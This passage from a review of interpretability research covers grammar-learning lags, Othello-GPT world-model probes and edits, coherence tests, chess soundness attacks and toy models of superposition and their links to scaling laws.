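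For each pair of sentences, the team picked out the short phrase that contained the grammatical difference, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. The lag was the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed ones. These are the results for the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained three times:

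| Phenomenon | Example | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, changing the verb | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, changing the subject | The students perform / The student perform | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular participles | The mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
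| Sentences with "there" | There is soon to be / willing to be | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

To judge significance, the team randomly split the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and checked how often a random split produced an equally long lag. The smaller and larger models generally showed a lag too. For most phenomena, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement was not just a product of the 80% threshold.

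However, the team selected these five phenomena from 67 sets of sentence pairs. It removed sets that the models learned too early or never learned, or that didn't suit the method. Six sets remained, and the team dropped one because it showed no lag. Five out of six is still a good result, but it covers a small part of English grammar.

The random divisions also leave another explanation open. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and common words may be easier to learn. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if it first appeared after the model had learned the rule. Unexposed pairs can still follow a rule that the model has seen in thousands of other sentences. The lag is far shorter than the thousandfold delay in Power and colleagues' network. The study therefore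 supports the modest claim that these models handle familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones.

### Early warnings

Barez and colleagues concluded in 2026 that nobody had shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. There is better support for the more general idea that internal changes can come before changes in behaviour. They describe one study in which a language model developed attention patterns that follow sentence structure before it improved on a grammar test, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another, a model formed circuits for recalling facts while its factual knowledge had plateaued.

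But nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, since researchers analysed the finished mechanism and then searched for it in earlier copies of the model. A useful warning would have to come before anyone knew what the mechanism was. Some researchers have made real forecasts, but not necessarily from a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on a task and measures how much sooner the ability appears. Researchers can then predict whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

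## Othello and the search for world models

Experiments with Othello shaped expectations about what networks learn, especially whether a network that only predicts the next token can represent the situation the tokens describe. In 2022, researchers found that a small transformer trained on lists of Othello moves kept track of the board, which it had never been shown. Many people concluded that language models probably keep track of the world in a similar way.

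That conclusion combines three claims, which need different evidence:

1. **Decoding**: researchers can read the state of the world from the model's activations.
2. **Use**: the model relies on this information when it makes predictions.
3. **Coherence**: the model treats the same situation the same way however it arose, and treats different situations differently.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", which requires only decoding, from a strong sense, which also requires use, coherence and generalisation to new situations.

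### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc can change colour many times in one game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, wrote each Othello game as a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each disc placed. They trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its input did not include the rules or show that C4 is next to C5. They trained one version on championship games (about 140,000, including a fifth set aside for validation) and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

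On games held out from training, the synthetic version's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To test whether the network had memorised games, the team trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was only 0.02%. So the network can't have been reproducing whole games from memory. It may still have seen some of the test positions in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

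The team then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small two-layer networks. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so the team concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

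A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from a simpler record of the moves. Its poor results on the untrained network make this less likely, but they don't show that Othello-GPT uses the board. To test that, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and then let the network finish its prediction. They compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

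The second result is particularly strong evidence of use, since the network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from games it had seen. The team hoped its tools would eventually help with natural language, but left the question of whether the findings would generalise for future work.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The nonlinear result conflicted with the views of researchers who expected networks to store features as directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalled expecting the probe to be combining simpler, linear features. But the successful edits seemed like moderate evidence against this, and Nanda would have become notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability if the representation had been truly nonlinear.

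Nanda published this account after finding the answer, so it is weak evidence of what he expected beforehand. His second-hand report of two other researchers' opposing predictions about the same network is better evidence. He says that Chris Olah had pre-registered the prediction that the probe was computing the board from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original paper's authors, thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear.

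Nanda's reanalysis supported Olah's view. Some neurons were active on every other move, which suggested that the network tracked whose turn it was. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and the reverse on even moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so the useful fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. The network stored each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from that player's point of view.

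The difference matters even for a disc that nobody flips. Suppose Black opens at C5 and White replies at E6. The disc on C5 is black after both moves, but its label changes:

| Position | Next to move | Black disc on C5 | If the disc were white |
|---|---|---|---|
| After C5 | White | Theirs | Mine |
| After E6 | Black | Mine | Theirs |

A linear probe for "black" has to give a positive score to both entries in the third column and a negative score to both in the fourth. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when Black is next to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe can compute only

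score = am + bt + c.

The two black cases require −a − b + c > 0 and a + b + c > 0. Adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. So no linear probe on these two features can tell black from white. A nonlinear probe can use the product m × t, which is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned to combine the features this way.

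*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tested the new labels more thoroughly. With the old labels, linear probes were about 75% accurate, presumably because they could still tell empty squares from occupied ones. With "mine", "theirs" and "empty", they were 99.6% accurate, slightly better than the nonlinear probe with the old labels.

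Editing also became simpler. The team flipped a disc by adding a vector to the residual stream at several layers. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated method and 2.72 without an edit. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also reported near-perfect edits using linear directions.

### How much this supports linear representations

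Nanda called the result moderate evidence that networks represent features linearly in general. It deserves some weight because researchers used that hypothesis to find a simple structure that a careful earlier study had missed. And Wattenberg, who had reportedly expected the opposite, co-wrote the paper confirming the result.

But the result also shows how flexible the hypothesis is. The same activations represent the board nonlinearly if the feature is "black" and linearly if it is "mine". If researchers can keep redefining a feature until a linear probe finds it, it is hard to see what would count against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues recognised this problem and asked whether a neuron that stored the square of a distance would be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of something more useful for calculating gravity.

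There is independent evidence that "mine" and "theirs" are more than a convenient relabelling of the Othello board. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, and editing the model's activations along the "mine" and "theirs" directions changes its predicted moves as expected. More generally, a failed probe may only mean that the researcher tested for the wrong feature.

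Even the new probes leave out some structure. They use a separate direction for each combination of square and label, although squares and colours are distinct concepts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for what these directions have in common. So a list of directions can be accurate without being the best description of how the network organises the board.

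### Many local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move. A transformer can't, because its early layers have no access to the board that later layers computed at the previous move. With only eight layers and up to 59 moves to process, the network has to compute every board largely in parallel.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the rules the network uses. When a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs beside it, but it sometimes mislabels B4 or C4. Later layers then correct the mistake.

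The team found similar rules for choosing legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that were active almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns was present. In layers 4, 5 and 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

When the team ablated such neurons in layers 3–6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5%. If many overlapping rules support the same move, removing one neuron should make little difference. In the last layer, ablation instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress legal moves. The team suspected that this helps the network give all legal moves equal probability, as it should for random games.

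Lin and colleagues' best guess in their interim report was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. They thought the network was much larger than the task required, which gave it room for many special cases. A smaller network might have to learn something more general. Nikankin and colleagues later concluded that language models also use a bag of heuristics for arithmetic.

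These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a large set of local rules can still produce an accurate representation of the board that the network then uses. But they undermine the idea that a network whose activations represent the board must also contain a neat simulation of the game.

### What the probes and edits leave open

At 99.6% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77% of the time if mistakes were independent and equally common everywhere. The board may also be decodable from simpler networks than one might expect. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that linear board representations emerge even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, although they get stronger in deeper networks.

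The edits show that the network's internal board influences its predicted moves, but not that every prediction depends on it. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the whole board was correct with the first layer at which all the legal moves were correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same pattern appeared when they checked only the squares that made those moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to predict moves using simpler rules.

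Yet edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The team therefore suggested that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, and that only some of them use the board. If so, an edit can control the network's answer even when another circuit could have produced the original answer without the board.

The network also gives more probability to illegal moves late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this probability totaled 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the original 0.01%, which counted only the network's single most likely move. The paper's linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and separate three ways of breaking the rules, but it leaves open for later work whether the network uses this information.

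### Testing whether the world is coherent

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column equal probability uses no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

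Two proposed tests use longer sequences. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Its precision score is the share of the differences found by the model that are real, and its recall score is the share of the real differences that the model finds.

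The team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all of the models' next turns were legal, and probes could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The team also tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT:

| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
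| Manhattan, shortest routes with varied distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores had practical consequences. In one test, the team replaced some of each model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The model trained on shortest routes still produced a valid journey 66% of the time when the team replaced 1% of its turns, but only 6% of the time when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random routes produced a valid journey 51% of the time even when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

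The synthetic Othello-GPT passed these tests almost perfectly, although people sometimes cite this paper as evidence against world models in general. The championship version failed, so the training data seem to matter a great deal. Random games include many strange positions and many routes to the same position, while expert games mostly avoid legal but bad moves. Ordinary text resembles expert games in this respect, since people choose what to write.

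The comparison between championship and synthetic games isn't entirely fair, because there were far fewer championship games. But the Manhattan results suggest that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. The data with varied distances contained about ten times as many journeys as the data with ordinary shortest routes, but the model trained on it was no more coherent overall.

### What a network carries over to new tasks

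In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned to predict a world uses the same world when it learns something new. They labelled each Othello board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer to any two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should reasonably often give different answers to different boards.

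For transformers, training on Othello had little benefit by these measures. The score for treating identical boards alike was 0.703 after training on 20 million games and 0.708 for an untrained network. The score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.843 to 0.624 with training. The four other types of network got better at treating identical boards alike but, like transformers, got worse at telling different boards apart.

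The team found that the trained networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. This makes sense for networks trained only to predict moves, because distinguishing two boards does little to improve predictions until the difference affects which moves are legal.

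The same paper describes a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. After fine-tuning it to predict gravitational forces, the team searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different, physically meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems, although Newton's laws had generated all the orbits.

These results concern what a network learns easily from new examples, so they don't show that the board is missing from its activations. Random labels are also an unusual task, because knowing one board's label doesn't help predict another's. The team therefore tried more natural questions, such as which player has more discs, and networks that did better on the random labels generally did better on these too. It is less clear how closely these networks matched the original Othello-GPT, because the paper gives their rate of legal moves as about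 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

### Chess under attack

Chess was a test case for world models before Othello. According to *Chess-World-Model* (2026), Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether transformers trained on lists of chess moves could track the board, and Karvonen later looked for representations of the board and the players' skill. Both concluded that the models had learned something like the real game.

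Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a stricter standard. They called a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence, so one illegal move is enough to fail. They trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, tested them against an opponent that played legal moves chosen to provoke illegal ones, and found that none of the models was sound.

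A model trained on 10 million random games was far more likely to make an illegal move against some opponents than others. When it in effect played both sides, with any illegal moves by White corrected, it made an illegal move as Black in 17.2% of games. This rose to 67.3% against an opponent playing random legal moves, and to 97.2% against one that looked for positions where the model gave some illegal move a high probability.

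Another opponent chose moves to make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This should have been a good way to cause mistakes if the model relied on that board, but it succeeded in only 54.1% of games, less often than random moves did. Training the model to output the board alongside its moves hardly helped against the most successful opponent. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the boards they decoded had no causal role in most of their models.

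This usefully qualifies the evidence from the Othello edits, but the probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe was less accurate after the last layer than just before it. A chess model might likewise use the board in the middle layers and retain only part of it at the end. Soundness is also a very demanding standard. The original Othello-GPT would fail it too, because it makes at least a few illegal moves.

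### From Othello to language models

Some people soon drew conclusions about language models from the Othello work. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that it supported the conclusion that "LLMs build world models" (*Map Users and Mapmakers*, 2026). *From Tokens to States* (2026) calls Othello-GPT the cleanest demonstration of world models in the activations of language models, and says the same structure appears at scale.

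Nanda was more cautious, thinking it plausible that a large enough language model would learn a world model wherever this improved its predictions, but regarding that as an empirical question that Othello couldn't settle. Othello-GPT has only one task, and tracking the board is extremely useful for it. Storing two numbers for each of the 64 squares would take up 128 of the 512 dimensions in its residual stream. A language model has many other uses for that space and can often manage with simpler shortcuts. For example, it can locate a chess piece by looking up the last move that mentioned it.

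The expectation that researchers can decode facts about the world from simple directions in a model's activations has the best support in large models. *From Tokens to States* reports that Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of geographical space and calendar time in Llama-2, an open language model from Meta. But finding these representations doesn't show how the model acquired them or what it does with them. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that tasks such as Othello, chess and language are too complex to show which statistical patterns produce the geometry of a model's representations. The representation of space, for example, may arise because places that are close together appear in similar texts.

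In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They found that the models learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways, and called this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis. This shows that the result isn't limited to one small GPT, but it doesn't test what language models learn about the world from ordinary text, because these models learned from Othello games.

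The evidence that models use these representations is mixed. In the calendar studies of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues' edits changed the month the model counted from, but Gupta and colleagues' edits along the weekday circle hardly affected the hour it predicted.

There is much weaker evidence that language models have coherent world models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a coherent model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one possible arrangement, but scored 0.21 for compression, which tests this kind of consistency, and 0.56 for distinction recall, which tests whether a model tells apart statements that leave different possibilities. The best compression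 score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

These models are far behind those of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between solving puzzles and treating equivalent descriptions alike is more informative, because it shows that good answers alone don't establish coherence. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that the evidence mostly supports world models in the weak sense, but that stronger ones are possible where the training data cover a domain densely enough.

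Testing from behaviour whether a language model has a coherent world model is even harder when the model works as an agent. It can keep a map or a list of facts in a file, or write a program that simulates its surroundings, and consult these as it works. Such a system could behave coherently even if the model's activations represented only fragments of the world. Researchers could read the file, but it would not show what the model represents internally.

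## Small autoencoders and superposition

Othello-GPT has more than enough dimensions to represent its board, but a language model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions. The small autoencoders that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 show how superposition makes this possible, and when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### The network

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input x lists the values of n features, and the network squeezes them into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

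h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. If two features have overlapping directions, activating one changes the reading of the other. This effect, called interference, is the drawback of superposition.

Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

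where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count. The features are independent, each active with probability p and, when active, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The team also trained a version without the ReLU. It kept the m most important features, gave them directions at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. Networks with the ReLU did the same when features were active most of the time. As features became rarer, these networks began to store more features than they had dimensions.

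### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single dimension. The network could store one feature perfectly and always guess the same value for the other. The best guess is the dropped feature's average value, p/2, and the expected squared error is then its variance:

p/3 − p²/4

Or the network could store the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, its reading is x₁ and the ReLU turns the second feature's reading of −x₁ into 0, so both readings are right.

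Errors occur only when both features are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6. There are two such errors, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected cost is

p²/3.

Superposition therefore gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, dropping a feature adds about 0.016 to the loss and superposition adds about 0.0008, roughly a nineteenth as much.

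The ReLU is essential to this result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, shows that the best linear reading of h can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Losing half of each of two features adds as much error as losing all of one, so superposition doesn't reduce a linear network's error.

The threshold of 4/7 depends on details that are easy to overlook. Shi and colleagues work through a similar example in which an active feature always has the value 1 and the network guesses 0 for a dropped feature, and they get a threshold of 1/2. The same calculation for all four combinations gives:

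| Value of an active feature | Guess for a dropped feature | Superposition is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Its average | p = 4/7 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | p = 1 |
| Always 1 | Its average | p = 1/3 |
| Always 1 | 0 | p = 1/2 |

All four agree that superposition pays when features are rare, but a researcher shouldn't carry any of these numbers over to a language model.

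### The phase diagram

Whether superposition gives the lower loss also depends on how important the features are. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance I, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 with superposition and I(p/3 − p²/4) if the second feature is dropped. Superposition therefore has the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). With I = 0.1 this threshold is 0.16, so an unimportant feature has to be much rarer before including it lowers the loss despite the interference it causes.

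Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature was active from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The resulting map, which they called a phase diagram, had three regions: one where the network dropped the second feature, one where it gave that feature the whole dimension, and one where it stored both features in superposition.

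The boundaries looked sharp. The team could explain this by comparing the loss formulas for the three solutions, since the solution with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. They found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions.

However, the formulas compare only solutions that the team thought of. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias and found a fourth solution, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are common and important, the two weights can both be close to 1/√2, so the network reconstructs each feature as the average of the two. For equally important features, the loss is exactly p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and outputting that feature's mean. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly,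 which explains a blurry area in the team's diagram.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the phase diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. So the sharp regions are real features of this network, but their shapes depend partly on its design.

### Triangles and pentagons

With three features in two dimensions, the network can place the directions 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a dot product of −1/2. When one feature is active, the other two get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. But Shi and colleagues point out that if all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is zero. It is also zero when none is active, so no decoder could distinguish these two inputs.

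With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the team's networks arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. If one feature has the value 1, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero but leaves false readings of 0.31 for the feature's two neighbours.

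A negative bias can reduce these false readings, but it also reduces the true ones. Removing the false readings completely while still reading a value of 1 correctly would require a bias of about −0.45 and longer directions. The network would then read a value of 0.5 as only 0.28. Training produced a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

When the team made one feature more common, the other directions in the pentagon moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

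### Fractions of a dimension

The team then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. They expected the number of stored features to rise steadily as features became rarer. It did rise, but not steadily. Over a wide range of rarity, the networks stored about two features per dimension. The features had formed opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example.

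To see what individual features were doing, the team measured how much of a dimension each one had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. For a pentagon with directions of length 1, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5, or 2/5 of a dimension. The networks' features clustered around a few such fractions:

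| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Most of these shapes are also solutions to a classic physics problem, how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to stay as far apart as possible. Five electrons form a triangle with one electron above it and one below. Five features in that shape would average 3/5 of a dimension each, but the features clustered at 2/3 and 1/2 instead, because the triangle and the opposite pair lie at right angles and do not interfere with each other. A 30-dimensional network can therefore arrange its features in many small shapes, each in its own few dimensions.

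Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explained why such neat groups form. They trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the features' fractions nearly always added up to the number of dimensions, which is the largest sum possible. They proved that when the sum reaches this limit, the features must split into groups that don't interfere with one another, with the directions in each group spread evenly. All the shapes in the table satisfy this condition. Very rare features fitted the theory less exactly because some of them spread across several groups.

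### The forecast

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise to real networks, as would the division of neurons into those that respond to one feature and those that respond to several, and "perhaps" a link between superposition and adversarial examples. They called the geometry and the learning dynamics "much more uncertain", and suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model because it seemed "too elegant to be true".

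Many researchers acted on the first part of this forecast. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says the toy model prompted efforts to recover features from superposition with dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. Those efforts assume that superposition occurs in language models, which is hard to check directly without a list of the models' true features.

### Superposition and the loss of language models

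One way around this problem is to use the toy to make a prediction that doesn't require such a list. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a modified version of the toy to predict how a model's loss falls as the model gets wider (as its vectors gain dimensions). They gave features different frequencies instead of different importances, and adjusted weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

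When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most common features. Its loss came from the features it left out, so the effect of extra width depended on how common those features were. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies also followed one.

When superposition was strong, the network stored every feature, and its loss came from interference. The loss was then roughly inversely proportional to width for many different distributions of feature frequency. Geometry explains why. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is at least

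(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. For 10,240 features, going from 50 to 100 dimensions lowers this minimum from 0.0199 to 0.0099. The rule failed only when frequencies fell very steeply from common features to rare ones, in which case the loss fell even faster with width.

The team compared this prediction with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the model's last vector into logits. These models have tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

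The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, as predicted. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to the predicted −1, though each differs from it by about twice the stated uncertainty.

This is the best quantitative match between the toy and large models, but it could have other explanations. Randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measured overlaps show that token directions are well spread out but don't show that training arranged them specially. Liu and colleagues also mention an earlier toy model in which loss is inversely proportional to width because many parameters do the same job and their errors average out. They considered this model less relevant to language models because it applies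 mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

Depth is another complication, because wider language models usually have more layers as well. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two effects with the formula

loss = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. It fitted data from Pythia and Chinchilla well. For a model with the best balance of width and depth, the formula implies that limited width contributes twice as much loss as limited depth. But Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance for these fits, and the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to test width and depth conclusively. Both also worked on the 2025 paper, so this extends that work and isn't an independent check.

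Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support a connection between superposition and loss, but that the mechanism is not yet established. The prediction that superposition would generalise has therefore held up well for token directions, where the features are known. It is still a plausible assumption for the features inside a model's layers.

### Storing features and computing with them

Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks "noisily" simulate much larger networks with no interference. This would require a network to compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The researchers trained another toy model to output the absolute values of 100 features using only 40 neurons. When features were rare enough, the model computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons.

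In theory, though, a network can store many more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues describe a proof of this for features that are either present or absent. The number of such features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, but for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features. Evidence that a model stores a huge number of features therefore doesn't show that it can compute with each of them.

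### Neurons that respond to several things

In 2022, the team's main evidence that the toy model resembled real networks was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Researchers had often seen such neurons in language models, and the toy model offered an explanation. Each of its neurons responded to one feature when features were common, but more neurons responded to several as features became rarer.

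But superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. If a network rotates the features' directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and don't interfere. They also describe networks that had enough neurons for every feature but still developed polysemantic neurons, because several features happened to start on the same neuron and training kept them there.

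The prediction that real networks would have both kinds of neuron was safe, since people had already observed both. It also supports superposition less than it seemed to at the time. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition more strictly, requiring that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still read each feature accurately.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Superposition gives an attacker a way to do this. If 50 features interfere weakly with an important one, small changes to all 50 can add up to a large error in the value the model computes for that one. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

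Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applied to real networks, since there were already good explanations of adversarial examples that didn't involve superposition. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) credits Gorton and Lewis with showing in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit superposition and that training against attacks reduces superposition.

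Elimadi's explanation is that training against attacks makes a network drop fragile features. To test this, Elimadi trained toy models with 20 dimensions on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The models trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak features. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the size of the attacks depended on the size of the whole input. An attack could therefore be several times as large as any weak feature, which makes the result less surprising. Elimadi says the natural next step is to study real models.

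### Jumps during training

In one toy network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, individual features suddenly jumped from occupying one fraction of a dimension to another during training, and the loss dropped as they did. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

Liu and Gore's formula suggests that the smooth fall in loss over training has a different cause, the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. As a model becomes confident about the next token, the softmax increasingly slows further improvement, and the loss falls in proportion to τ^(−1/3). Pythia models of different sizes followed this curve closely once the team subtracted each model's final loss. The 2022 toy model has no softmax, so it could not have shown this effect.

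A smooth total could still hide many small jumps, but researchers can't check this without knowing which features to follow.

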